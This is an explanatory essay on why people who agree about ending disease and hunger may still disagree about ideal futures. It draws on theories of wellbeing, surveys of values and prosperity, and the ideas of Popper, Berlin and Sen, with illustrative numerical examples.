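# Why the choice of an ideal future becomes contested once basic problems are solved

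## The claim and the terms it needs

People with very different values agree that disease, hunger and violence should end. According to an argument in moral philosophy that writers on the long-term future have recently taken up, they will favor different futures once these problems are solved, and a change that some welcome as progress will look to others like a setback.

A few terms make the argument easier to state. A *view* is a set of values that ranks possible futures. It may belong to a person or a group, or come from a moral theory. A *shared goal* is a change that nearly every view in play counts as an improvement, such as ending hunger. A view's *ideal future* is the one it ranks highest among the futures that people could bring about. The argument then runs in four steps:

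1. Different views share many goals.
2. Much of that sharing rests on instrumental goods, which people want because they help to get other things.
3. People can complete those goals, or come so close that little more is to be gained from them.
4. What remains is mostly a choice among intrinsic goods, which people value for their own sake, and different views rank these differently.

All four steps appear in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought. Its examples of widely wanted goods are health, wealth and autonomy. Forethought expects agreement to break down as people "max out" on such goods, and likens that point to a fork in the road that may be very far from today's world.

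### Instrumental and intrinsic goods

The usual way to tell the two kinds of good apart is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need, which is good because it meets their needs. Meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. If a person is then asked why pleasure is good, she may reply that it just is, which means she takes pleasure to be intrinsically good.

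Two people can agree that something is good but disagree about why. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter in themselves, wants people to be healthy because illness hurts and health makes enjoyment easier. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants also favours health, because illness gets in the way of most plans. As Forethought points out, neither regards health as good in itself. They can fund the same hospital without finding out that they disagree about what makes a life good.

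Step two is limited to "much of that sharing" because some of today's agreement is about what people value for its own sake. William Frankena's list of things that people have held to be intrinsically good, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes health, strength, freedom, peace, security, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, power and a good reputation. For anyone who accepts those entries, the agreement about health is partly an agreement about ends. Similarly, Aristotle reported that everyone thinks pain is bad, and that judgement is surely part of why people want to cure painful diseases. These cases weaken step two more than they weaken the argument, because step three can cover them as well. A world that has got rid of disease, and the pain that came with it, still has to decide what else to do.

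Wealth is the awkward case for step three. More money can always buy something more, so strictly speaking the goal is never complete. But money helps only when somebody spends it, so two people who agree to keep getting richer for a long time will still have to settle what to spend it on.

Something can be good *for* a person without making the world better. If John is a villain, his health is good for John, but one might still think it bad that he is healthy. Ranking whole futures therefore requires an account of what benefits individuals, how much those benefits count, and whether anything else counts.

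### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers use *wellbeing* to mean whatever is ultimately good for a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers now standardly sort theories of wellbeing into three groups.

*Hedonism* is the view that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. *Preference satisfaction*, also known as the desire theory, is the view that wellbeing is getting what one wants. The want has to actually come true; believing that it has is not enough. An *objective list* theory is the view that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people, and that their worth doesn't come down to pleasure or satisfied desire.

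Thought experiments show where the three theories disagree. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, such as those of writing a great novel, without her knowing she was attached to it. Hedonism seems to imply that she should plug in. On the desire theory she loses out, because she wanted to write a novel and only seems to have written one. An objective list that includes achievement counts against the machine for a similar reason. The desire and objective list theories disagree about another case, made famous by John Rawls. A brilliant mathematician, fully informed about her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. On the desire theory this may well be the best life for her, while a defender of an objective list can say that she is wasting her life.

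These disputes are old, and neither side has made an obvious mistake. A hedonist has to prefer a world that contains only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but with knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. G. E. Moore thought this preference absurd. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the experience machine, because a hedonist can explain the common reaction against it by saying that people who believe their activities matter apart from the pleasure they bring probably get more pleasure from them.

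In ordinary life, we seldom have to choose between the three accounts of wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, describe their present overlap as contingent and give two reasons for it. We usually help people by giving them money, education or health, which are useful whatever wellbeing is. The objective goods that people say they want also tend to make their experiences better. Neither reason need hold for a civilisation able to design new kinds of beings. It might fill the future with "happiness machines", blissful but without autonomy or growth, and on an objective list theory that future would lack almost everything of value. Or it might support lives full of striving and understanding, which a hedonist could regard as a tremendous waste of resources that might have produced bliss.

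The threefold scheme does not cover every view. Some philosophers hold hybrid theories, on which knowledge benefits a person only if she also wants it or enjoys it. A hybrid theorist would see little value in either ignorant bliss or joyless study, so hybrid theories add another ranking without resolving the disagreement. People can also agree about what makes a life go well and still disagree about the ideal future, because some find intrinsic value in untouched wilderness and others in equality.

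### An example with numbers

A *joint improvement*, which economists call a Pareto improvement, is a change that makes things better on at least one view and worse on none. For example, a hedonist and a "scholar" who values knowledge and achievement might score four projects against the world as it is. The scores here are illustrative.

| Project | Hedonist | Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Cure a disease | +10 | +9 |
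| End hunger | +8 | +8 |
| Turn a region over to passive bliss | +10 | −12 |
| Turn the region over to demanding study | −12 | +10 |
| Give half the region to each | −1 | −1 |

The negative scores come from what each project would displace. People in the region now lead ordinary lives with some pleasure and some learning. Passive bliss would end the learning, and demanding study would use up the time and energy that now go into enjoyment.

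Curing the disease and ending hunger are joint improvements, and together they bring the totals to 18 for the hedonist and 17 for the scholar. Neither of the remaining projects is a joint improvement. The split of the region in the last row is not one either, and no other split would be if scores grow in proportion to the area each project receives. The hedonist would avoid a loss only if the area for bliss were at least 1.2 times the area for study, and the scholar only if the area for study were at least 1.2 times the area for bliss. Both conditions hold only if both areas are zero, so the region stays as it is. Multiplying all of either person's scores by ten would leave both conditions unchanged, so the result does not depend on treating one of the hedonist's points as worth one of the scholar's.

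Mixtures are worth checking because a combination can succeed even when its parts would fail separately. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about littering. Bob starts recycling, Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better as a result.

The deadlock over the region depends on the size of the losses. If each person's loss were 4 instead of 12, giving each of them half the region would raise both scores by 3, and both would agree to divide it. With equal gains and equal losses, an even split fails only when each person dislikes the other's project more than she likes her own. The example also leaves out projects that nobody thought to list, such as a region of enjoyable learning, which at +6 for both would be another joint improvement. A defender of the argument can reply that this only postpones the deadlock, since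 people can complete that project too, but the reply assumes that the supply of such projects runs out. The example shows that a deadlock is possible, but it isn't evidence that people's real views follow this pattern.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

It is tempting to treat the following claims as one, and the argument becomes much harder to assess if one does:

- The views rank ideals differently.
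- No joint improvement remains.
- One view's ideal is a heavy loss for another.

In the example, all three are true once the disease and the hunger are gone. The hedonist's ideal is a world with both shared goals met and the whole region in bliss. This world scores 28 for her and 5 for the scholar. The scholar's own ideal scores 27 for him and 6 for her.

Suppose instead that bliss is worth +10 to the hedonist and +9 to the scholar, while study is worth +9 to the hedonist and +10 to the scholar. Their ideals still differ. If the whole region goes to bliss, no joint improvement remains, because any shift towards study makes the hedonist worse off. But the scholar now gets 26 out of a possible 27, so he loses almost nothing by not getting his ideal future.

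A heavy loss can also lie ahead while many joint improvements remain. In the original table, before anyone has cured the disease, the two ideals are already far apart, but the two people still have good reason to work together. "No joint improvement remains" describes a state of the world, whereas the other two claims compare ideals. They are linked in one way, because if two people had the same ideal, moving to it from anywhere worse would be a joint improvement. So if they find no joint improvements left before reaching an ideal they share, they must have overlooked a change that was open to them.

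The claim of heavy loss thus needs a separate premise. Forethought supplies one by arguing that a *mostly-great future* is a narrow target. Moorhouse and MacAskill define such a future as one with at least half the value of the best feasible future. If only a small range of outcomes meets that standard on any given view, even modest remaining disagreement could put each side's ideal outside the other's range. Someone who doubts that the target is narrow can accept the four-step argument and still expect the losers to do rather well.

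Whether one future is half as good as another also depends on where zero is. Moorhouse and MacAskill put zero at extinction and measure value by gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if an even chance of getting it or near-term extinction is better than getting the other for certain. The table puts zero at the present, so the scholar keeps 5 points out of 27 in the hedonist's ideal, less than a fifth. If both people think the present world is 100 points better than extinction, then measured from extinction he keeps 105 out of 127, or about 83 per cent, although neither has changed their mind about any project.

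### Disagreement about facts and about values

Many disagreements about the future come from different predictions rather than different ideals. In Forethought's example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson built his account of ethics around the distinction between disagreements in belief and disagreements in attitude, which he drew in *Ethics and Language* (1944), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. Most moral disputes involve both. Science can normally settle the disagreements in belief, which often helps with those in attitude, but according to an Oxford University Press summary of his argument, people who agree completely about the facts may still disagree ethically.

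The hedonist and the scholar could disagree about the region in either way. They might expect different things of life there, for instance whether the bliss would last or fade within a year, and a trial could show who was right. The scores in the table represent the disagreement that remains when both accept the same description of life in the region and one of them still recoils from it. Only this kind of disagreement supports step four.

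How much people agree today is a poor guide to how far apart their ideals are. Disputes over facts make their values look further apart than they are, and wanting the same instrumental goods makes them look closer.

Faerna (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and the “Fact/Value Entanglement”*, discusses Hilary Putnam's thesis that facts and values are too entangled to separate sharply. For example, calling the people in the blissful region "well" or "stunted" both describes and judges them. The four-step argument does not need a sharp separation, but it does need some people who would still rank the same futures differently after each had taken in everything the other thought relevant.

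## Prosperity and disagreement, predicted since 1751 and surveyed since 1970

Prosperity might make people quarrel less, because much of politics is about who gets what, and people have little reason to fight over something everyone has plenty of. If the same holds for conflict in general, ending hunger and disease should bring people's ideals closer together, or at least make the differences matter less.

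### What abundance would settle

Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined a world where nature supplies everyone with whatever they could want, without any work. The weather makes clothes unnecessary, food and drink are within reach, and people spend their days on music, poetry, contemplation and friendship. Hume thought that nobody in this world would ever have come up with property. Rules about who owns what exist because they are useful, and they would have no use where anyone whose cup is taken can reach for another just as good.

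He pointed out that people already treat some things this way. Nobody claims the air, and where fertile land is plentiful and people are few, they treat land in much the same way. In a dry country with land to spare, people may own water but not land.

Hume's reasoning works for goods that have substitutes. It applies less well to the hedonist and the scholar, who want the same region used in different ways. More land would help if each only wanted some place run according to their own ideal, which is one reason later writers connect abundance with compromise. But it would not satisfy a scholar who thinks a blissful, ignorant life is a waste wherever somebody lives it, even if he had a library of his own.

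Hume also imagined a world no richer than ours in which everyone cares as much about other people's interests as about their own. Property would again have no use, since neighbours would help each other without any contract. But such kindness would not settle the dispute between the hedonist and the scholar, who may already have it. Both want the people in the region to do well, and they disagree about what doing well consists of.

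In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during the Depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a hundred years later. That requires growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He thought that without major wars or a large increase in population, humanity could solve its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or come within sight of solving it. People would then face their "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom and leisure to live well.

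This is close to the second and third steps of the argument, that people can complete the shared goals that are means to other things, and that the question of ends remains. Keynes expected this question to be hard, because people had spent countless generations learning to strive and not to enjoy, and he thought most of the idle rich of his day had failed at it badly. But he did not take the fourth step. He seems to have assumed that people would broadly agree on the answer, and would come to see the love of money as a kind of illness and admire those who take direct enjoyment in things.

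Not everyone would accept that ideal. Keynes mocked the "purposive" man, who loves his cat's kittens rather than his cat, and in truth only the kittens' kittens. Someone who cares most about achievement, or about the people of the far future, is purposive in this sense. She could agree with all of Keynes's economics and still think his age of leisure had the wrong priorities.

### Wants that growth cannot satisfy

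Keynes thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, which they feel whatever their neighbours have. He made an exception for relative needs, which people feel only because meeting those needs would lift them above their neighbours. Relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living.

The economist Fred Hirsch later argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that growth cannot satisfy wants of this kind. A *positional good*, such as rank, is one whose worth depends on having more of it than others. Suppose a hundred people want ten senior posts, and employers pick the applicants with the longest schooling. Ten applicants have sixteen years of it and the other ninety have twelve. The country then becomes rich enough for everyone to study for four more years. The ten now have twenty years and the ninety have sixteen, so the same ten people get the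 posts. Between them, the hundred have spent 400 more years in school. They may have enjoyed those years or learned a lot, but the extra schooling did not improve anyone's chance of getting a post.

Wants like these guarantee that some conflict will outlast prosperity, but they give the fourth step little support. The hundred applicants agree about what is worth having, and they compete because only ten can have it. The hedonist and the scholar, by contrast, might be happy to live in obscurity in a world that suited their values. Power and a good reputation are both on Frankena's list of intrinsic goods and are both at least partly positional, so the two kinds of conflict overlap for people who value either for its own sake.

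A society can also ease the competition by offering more pursuits in which people can excel, so that one person can be the best chess player in town and another the best gardener. This works only if people want to be first at something, rather than all wanting to be first at whatever their neighbours admire most.

### A change of priorities in Western Europe

Keynes was guessing how people behave once they feel secure. By 1970 much of Western Europe had grown rich enough for the political scientist Ronald Inglehart to start measuring their behavior. *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971) began from the hypothesis that people give most attention to their most important unmet need. A man lost in a desert looks first for water, then for food, then for a margin of security, and later perhaps for possessions that impress his acquaintances. Inglehart believed that part of the Western middle class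 had moved beyond all of these stages, including the last, a more hopeful view than Keynes's account of relative needs. He also thought that people tend to keep the priorities they form when young, so change would come mainly as a generation raised in affluence replaced one that remembered war and scarcity.

In February and March 1970, polling firms asked national samples totaling 10,392 people over 15 in six countries to choose the two most desirable of four goals: maintaining order, giving people more say in important political decisions, fighting rising prices, and protecting freedom of speech. Inglehart called the combination of order and prices "acquisitive" and that of political say and free speech "post-bourgeois". He later renamed them "materialist" and "postmaterialist".

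| Country | Sample | Order and prices | Political say and free speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1,230 | 30% | 17% |
| Belgium | 1,298 | 32% | 14% |
| Italy | 1,822 | 35% | 13% |
| France | 2,046 | 38% | 11% |
| Germany | 2,021 | 43% | 10% |
| Britain | 1,975 | 36% | 8% |

Four goals make six possible pairs, so people answering at random would choose each pair about 17 per cent of the time. Respondents chose the acquisitive pair roughly twice as often as that. They chose the post-bourgeois pair at the random rate only in the Netherlands, where Inglehart considered the data less reliable. About half the respondents in each country chose one goal of each kind or did not give two answers.

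Younger people were more likely than older people to put political liberties first. This fits the generational explanation, but the younger people also had more schooling, and a single round of interviews cannot distinguish a lasting difference between generations from one that fades as people age. Inglehart acknowledged that a conclusive test would take decades.

His account of politics predates the four-step argument and resembles it. He wrote that workers and owners in industrial society shared acquisitive values and fought because one side had what the other wanted. As more people took security for granted, he expected political divisions to follow differences in their underlying priorities.

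However, people with different priorities may still share the same ideals. Other answers in the survey indicated that most people valued all four goals. Someone who puts stable prices first and someone who puts free speech first may both want a future with both, and disagree only about what to work on next. Free speech is also useful to people with almost any aim, so we can infer little about a person's ideal future from the fact that she cares about it.

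### Values as a luxury good

More recent work compares people of different incomes within one country. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023) surveyed 1,198 Americans online for *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, roughly 500 Democrats, 500 Republicans and 200 independents. The sample was not nationally representative. Respondents gave their opinions on five economic issues, such as the minimum wage, and five social ones, such as abortion and immigration. They then divided 100 points among the ten issues according to how much each mattered to their choice of candidate.

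On average, respondents gave 9 points to each social issue and 11 to each economic one. The estimated weight on each social issue rose from 8.4 points in the lowest income group (under $10,000 a year) to 9.5 in the highest (at least $150,000), an increase of 13 per cent. By this estimate, the five social issues together received 42 points from the lowest group and 47.5 from the highest, so even the richest respondents gave more than half of their points to economic issues.

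Income by itself also explained almost none of the variation in individual people's answers. Each step further from the middle position on an issue went with about 3.5 more points for that issue, roughly three times the difference associated with going from the lowest income to the highest.

Enke and colleagues do not claim that the rich have stronger or more extreme values. In their model, a voter's overall score for a set of policies is

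*U* = (1 − *w*)*M* + *wP*,

where *M* is the voter's material benefit, *P* is how well the policies fit her values, and *w* is the weight she puts on values, which rises with income. The formula shows how prosperity could turn agreement into disagreement without changing anyone's values. Suppose that a policy brings two voters a material benefit of 8 each, and that by their values it is worth +10 to one and −10 to the other. If we use the survey's shares as a rough stand-in for *w*, the poorest voters have a *w* of 0.42 and the richest 0.475. At 0.42 the policy scores 8.84 for the first voter and 0.44 for the second, so both are in favour. At 0.475 it scores 8.95 and −0.55. The policy used to be a joint improvement, and now the second voter opposes it.

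I chose numbers that produce this result, and most would not. The second voter changes sides only if the material benefit is between about 72 and 90 per cent of the loss as measured by his values. Above that range he supports the policy whether he is rich or poor, and below it he opposes it either way.

Voting patterns are consistent with the model. In a nationally representative sample of about 4,000 people that covers the 2016 election, Enke and colleagues found that moral conservatives were more likely than moral liberals to vote Republican, by 60 percentage points among the richest third and 46 points among the poorest third. In the version of their paper published in 2025, they caution against the common story that values motivate working-class voters in particular. All of this evidence is correlational and compares different people, so it does not show that a country will argue more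 about values as it grows richer.

### Whether countries have grown more alike

If prosperity leads people to act on their values more, it matters a lot whether those values are becoming more alike. Inglehart's theory suggests that they might be, since economic security should shift values in the same direction in every country.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values* with data from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed new national samples in seven waves since 1981. They used the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice, with 406,185 respondents, and the 40 questions about values that appeared in every wave. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them by country for each question. They then calculated the standard deviation of those country averages, which grows as countries move apart.

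Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. Across all the questions, the standard deviation grew by about 0.004 per wave, or 0.024 between the first wave and the seventh, which is small on a scale from 0 to 1. On a few questions the spread grew sharply, by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia, and 42 per cent on whether obedience is important in children. These questions are all closely tied to what researchers call *emancipative values*, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group.

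The divergence could have appeared only because the survey added more unusual countries over time. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with only those countries that had taken part in at least three, four or five waves, and found divergence each time. It did slow down, however. In a fixed set of 33 countries, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the difference between the 2000s and the 2010s was not significant.

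The role of wealth is less clear. Of the five national characteristics they tested, only income per head significantly predicted how far a country's values lay from the world median, and once they accounted for these characteristics, the trend over time disappeared. They suggest that rising wealth may have caused the divergence, but they stress that nobody has established this. The link between wealth and unusual values held in Europe but was not significant in Asia or Africa. Countries with similar incomes also tended to have similar values in every survey wave, so people who expect values to converge can still hope that poorer countries will come to resemble richer ones as they catch up.

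In Jackson and Medvedev's comparison of Canada with Hong Kong, whether the gap in values widened or narrowed depends on the survey question. Income per head in both places rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On the 0 to 1 scale, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap widened from 0.20 to 0.30. The share of people who consider responsibility an important quality in children rose from 19 to 52 per cent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 per cent in Canada. Jackson and Medvedev present this as part of the same contrast, but the gap shrank from 34 percentage points to 5.

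The study also gives each country's average equal weight, regardless of population. These averages can move apart even as the citizens of each country come to agree. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which rose in some and fell in others.

### How values can rise together and still diverge

Other researchers have read the same survey as evidence that values are moving in a common direction. According to *Cultures and Persons*, an article on cultural differences, the political scientist Christian Welzel found that emancipative values rose in almost all the nations sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Secular values followed a similar pattern. Across 49 nations, he found signs that wealth encourages emancipative values and that these in turn encourage growth, though he extrapolated some scores for years without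 data. *Emancipating Sexuality*, which relies on the same survey, reports that the rise continued in the 2011–2014 wave. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) bases the finding in its title on a separate survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, which covered 150 unwritten rules of daily life.

These findings are compatible with divergence because an average can rise while the spread around it grows. For example, acceptance of homosexuality rose in both Canada and Hong Kong, but faster in Canada.

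A difference in speed may also be temporary. Suppose country B goes through exactly the same change as country A, forty years later. The figures are invented and give the percentage of people who accept some practice.

| Year | Country A | Country B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 80 | 85 | 60 | 25 |
| 120 | 90 | 85 | 5 |

A study of only the first forty years would show a sharp divergence, while one that started in year 40 would show convergence. Jackson and Medvedev's data cover 41 years. We would expect the recent levelling off whether the gap were about to close or about to become permanent.

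Delay can't be the whole explanation, because some countries have moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and last surveys, the share of Australians who thought obedience important in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while the share of Pakistanis who thought so rose from 32 to 49 per cent. On the seven questions with the most divergence, the averages for Asia and Africa barely changed. This is somewhat at odds with the rise Welzel found in almost all nations, although he used a broader index and looked at individual countries, while Jackson and Medvedev averaged over continents. The data seem to me to include both countries that are changing later and countries that are changing in a different direction, and forty years is too short to tell how many there are of each.

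### From present attitudes to ideal futures

The surveys are evidence against the idea that prosperity reliably brings agreement. Many countries became much richer between 1981 and 2022, but national averages did not converge overall. Concluding from this that people's ideal futures differ would require a large further inference.

None of the respondents lived in a world that had achieved its shared goals. Even the richest Americans in the study by Enke and colleagues gave a good part of their points to health care and taxes. Using these results to predict what people will want after they have dealt with disease and poverty means extrapolating far beyond the observed range.

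The questions are also about conduct and priorities, and people can answer them the same way for different reasons. A parent may want obedient children because she values obedience or because she lives somewhere dangerous, and safer streets could remove the second reason. Some of the divergence that Jackson and Medvedev measured may therefore come from differences in circumstances.

Agreement in the surveys can mislead just as easily. Emancipative values are largely about letting people choose how to live, and have little to do with what they should choose. The hedonist and the scholar could both accept divorce, oppose censorship and want children to be independent, yet disagree about what to do with the region. If every country shared Sweden's values, we would know something about how people would argue over the ideal future, but much less about which side they would take.

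A more direct survey would describe two futures, both free of hunger and disease, and ask people which they preferred. It could use the gambles with which Moorhouse and MacAskill define value to measure how much people would lose if the other future came about. If a hedonist would accept up to a 20 per cent risk of extinction to get her ideal instead of the scholar's, she values the scholar's ideal at 80 per cent of her own, which is a mild disagreement. If she would accept up to a 90 per cent risk, she values it at only a tenth. I would not trust the exact numbers much, since few people have practice in weighing such gambles, and two respondents may picture very different lives when they read the same description.

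## Agreement on improvements without an agreed ideal, 1945 to 2020

People are much less likely to misunderstand a description of hunger than a description of an ideal society. The philosopher Karl Popper based a method of political reform on this difference. If he was right, people can agree on one improvement after another without ever agreeing on an ideal society.

### Popper on evils and ideals

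Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) while teaching in New Zealand, as part of his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He contrasted two kinds of reformer. The *Utopian* engineer draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and then works towards it. The *piecemeal* engineer looks for the most urgent evils and fights them one institution at a time, for example with unemployment insurance or arbitration courts.

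Popper had already given his reasons in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society*, which the blogger leontrolski reposted for software developers in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022). He argued that people who suffer can judge for themselves that something is wrong, and everyone else can hardly claim that they would like to change places with them. Someone who proposes a whole new society has to show that it would work, be better, and be worth the suffering on the way there. Popper doubted that anyone could judge such a plan.

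In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, Popper called poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease "concrete" evils because many people experience them every day and can describe them to others. He thought we know ideal goods only from our own dreams and those of poets and prophets. He therefore recommended a minimum income to fight poverty, and hospitals and medical schools to fight disease. He thought people should pursue happiness privately, without making it an aim of politics.

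Imagining changing places with others helps the hedonist and the scholar agree as long as some people are starving, since neither would swap with them. It no longer helps when they consider the region where people live in passive bliss. The people there have no complaints, and the hedonist would gladly join them, but the scholar would not.

Popper gives two reasons for thinking that ideals are harder to agree on, but only one supports the four-step argument. The first is that nobody can predict what a complete reconstruction of society would bring. This is a disagreement about facts, which more experience might reduce. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, notes that Popper says we *cannot* have the knowledge that large-scale planning requires, although Popper argues only that we have had too little practice. Alexander thinks Popper was right anyway, because the Soviet Union practised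 for decades and failed. For example, if its plan called for 1,000 coffins in an area where only 800 people died, workers still had to make all 1,000.

Popper's other reason is that there is no scientific way to choose between two ends, so people may disagree about them even when they agree on the facts, as step four requires. He still considered ends open to argument, and argued about them himself, but he thought argument would not always settle the matter.

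### How rival ideals could lead to force

Popper also considered the pursuit of an ideal society dangerous. He starts from the premise, which many people would accept, that an action is rational only if it serves some end. It seems to follow that we must settle our ultimate end before we can act rationally in politics. But people disagree about ultimate ends, partly in the way that religions disagree, and a plan to rebuild society needs everyone to keep to the same end for a very long time. The Utopian must therefore "win over, or else crush" people with other ideals.

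He also has to prevent later changes to the ideal. If his successors adopt a new one halfway through, the steps already taken may have led away from it, and the sacrifices may have been for nothing. A ruler who silences unreasonable complaints will silence reasonable ones too, so even a benevolent dictator will find it hard to learn whether his measures work.

For a difference in ideals to turn violent in the way Popper describes, the rivals must also want the same society to follow a single plan, and they must prefer fighting to compromise or delay. The hedonist and the scholar disagree deeply about the region, but they might leave it as it is. Popper said that he did not object to political ideals as such, only to making a complete ideal the basis of all political action. He favoured an international court and police force, which many people at the time dismissed as Utopian. He explains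 how a disagreement about ideals could become violent, but not how many people have such a disagreement or how much is at stake in it.

Popper says less about what the piecemeal engineer should do after dealing with the worst evils. Presumably she moves on to lesser ones, but whether something is a lesser evil often depends on one's ideals. For example, Popper wanted governments to fight illiteracy as well as disease. If the people of a region were blissful but knew nothing, a scholar would see mass illiteracy, while a hedonist would see no problem.

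Popper would probably let people decide for themselves, since he wanted everyone to have the right to arrange their own life as far as is compatible with the equal rights of others. Robert Nozick later developed a similar idea into a framework of many communities. But some choices are hard to make separately, such as how much wilderness to keep or how large the population should be.

### Berlin on goods that exclude each other

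Popper's criticism allows that a perfect society might exist in theory, even if we have no good way to find it. The Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued that no such society could exist even in theory. His lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, first given in 1958 (Berlin, 1969), begins by imagining people who agree on all the ends of life. They would only have to decide on means, and experts or machines could do that for them, much as engineers and doctors settle their own disputes. Berlin did not think people could ever agree this fully, because good things conflict with one another.

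He explained how he came to this view in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address in Turin that The New York Review of Books published in 1988. As a student he had found the same three assumptions in nearly all the great philosophers: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a reliable way to discover it, and all the true answers fit together.

Reading Machiavelli made Berlin doubt that all genuine values fit together. Machiavelli admired the Roman Republic and thought it needed proud, brave citizens who knew how to seize an opportunity. He thought people who lived by the Christian virtues of humility and acceptance of suffering would never build such a state, and that ruthless men would trample them. He did not deny that these were virtues, but he thought a society had to choose between them and the Roman ones, and he preferred the Roman ones. Berlin found a similar lesson in the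 Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who believed that the cruel and oppressive society of Homeric Greece had produced poems that a more enlightened age could not.

Berlin's other examples are closer to ordinary politics. If the strong have complete liberty, the weak cannot have a decent life. A judge who always applies strict justice cannot show mercy, and a spontaneous person will not plan carefully. Berlin said that anyone who promised a perfect world reconciling all these goods must be using the words in a sense unknown to us. He concluded in *A Philosophical Self-Portrait* (Berlin, 1996) that the idea is incoherent and that such a world "cannot be conceived, let alone exist".

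Berlin distinguished his *pluralism* from relativism. Relativism treats values like tastes, so if one person prefers coffee and another champagne, there is nothing more to discuss. Berlin thought someone could understand why the ancient Greeks lived as they did, and even admire it, without wanting to live that way. He also thought people can intelligibly pursue many different ends, but not infinitely many.

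His argument rules out a world that contains every good in full. It does not rule out a best possible world on a given view, and that is all the term "ideal future" requires. Suppose that liberty and equality compete, so that the amount of liberty, *L*, and the amount of equality, *E*, always add up to 10. Nobody can have 10 of each. But someone who cares more about liberty, and for whom each further unit of either good adds less than the one before, might value a world at

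2√*L* + √*E*.

Her ideal has 8 units of liberty and 2 of equality, which scores 7.07. Someone with the opposite weights, who values a world at √*L* + 2√*E*, wants 2 units of liberty and 8 of equality. The two goods conflict for both people, but their ideals differ only because they weigh the goods differently. With the same weights, they would want the same world and regret the same losses. Berlin's claim about goods therefore supports step four only if people also weigh those goods differently.

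His claim also leaves open how much is at stake. The first person scores the other's ideal at 5.66, which is 80 per cent of the score she gives her own. An even split of 5 and 5 gives each of them about 95 per cent of their ideal's score. With these formulas, the conflict between liberty and equality is permanent but rather mild.

Berlin would have disliked the formulas. He thought that some human goals have no common measure, and that grading all values on one scale would reduce a moral decision to something a slide rule could do. If he was right, even one person's values may not determine a single ideal future. She might find that none of several futures is better than the others, and that they are not equally good either. This makes it harder to say what she would lose if somebody else got their way. Even so, Berlin's practical advice was close to the even split, a compromise with "so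 much liberty and so much equality" as the situation requires.

He also questioned the assumption that people can finish solving their shared problems. Children get the freedom and prosperity their grandparents longed for, then face new problems caused by those achievements. Society might therefore never reach a point where only the choice between ideals is left. However, the new problems need not be shared. The hedonist and the scholar would disagree from the start about Keynes's problem of how to use leisure well.

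Berlin nonetheless warned against exaggerating the conflict between values. He thought that people in different societies broadly agree about right and wrong, and that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering. This puts him close to Popper in practice.

### Sen on keeping only the agreed rankings

The economist Amartya Sen stated this approach more formally in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He argued that choosing between the available policies requires comparing them with one another, which we can do without first describing a perfectly just society. When several reasonable views rank the options differently, we can keep the comparisons on which they all agree and leave the others open. The result is a *partial ranking*, which orders some pairs of options but not others.

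For example, suppose a society could be in any of five states. In F there is famine, in P there is poverty but no famine, and in D everyone has a decent minimum. X and Y are more ambitious societies, each built around a different ideal. Three people rank the five states from best to worst.

| Person | Best | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | X | Y | D | P | F |
| Ben | Y | D | X | P | F |
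| Cora | D | X | Y | P | F |

Five states make ten pairs. Everyone ranks famine below the other four states, which gives four agreed comparisons. Everyone also ranks poverty below D, X and Y, which gives three more. They disagree on the remaining three pairs. Once the society has reached D, every further change would make things worse according to at least one person, although only Cora thinks D is the best it can do.

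A vote would not help them.

| Choice | Ada | Ben | Cora | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | X | Y | X | X |
| Y or D | Y | Y | D | Y |
| D or X | X | D | D | D |

The majority prefers X to Y, Y to D, and D to X, so whichever state they choose, two of the three would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in the eighteenth century. He is also one of Berlin's main examples of a thinker who expected reason to bring about a harmonious world.

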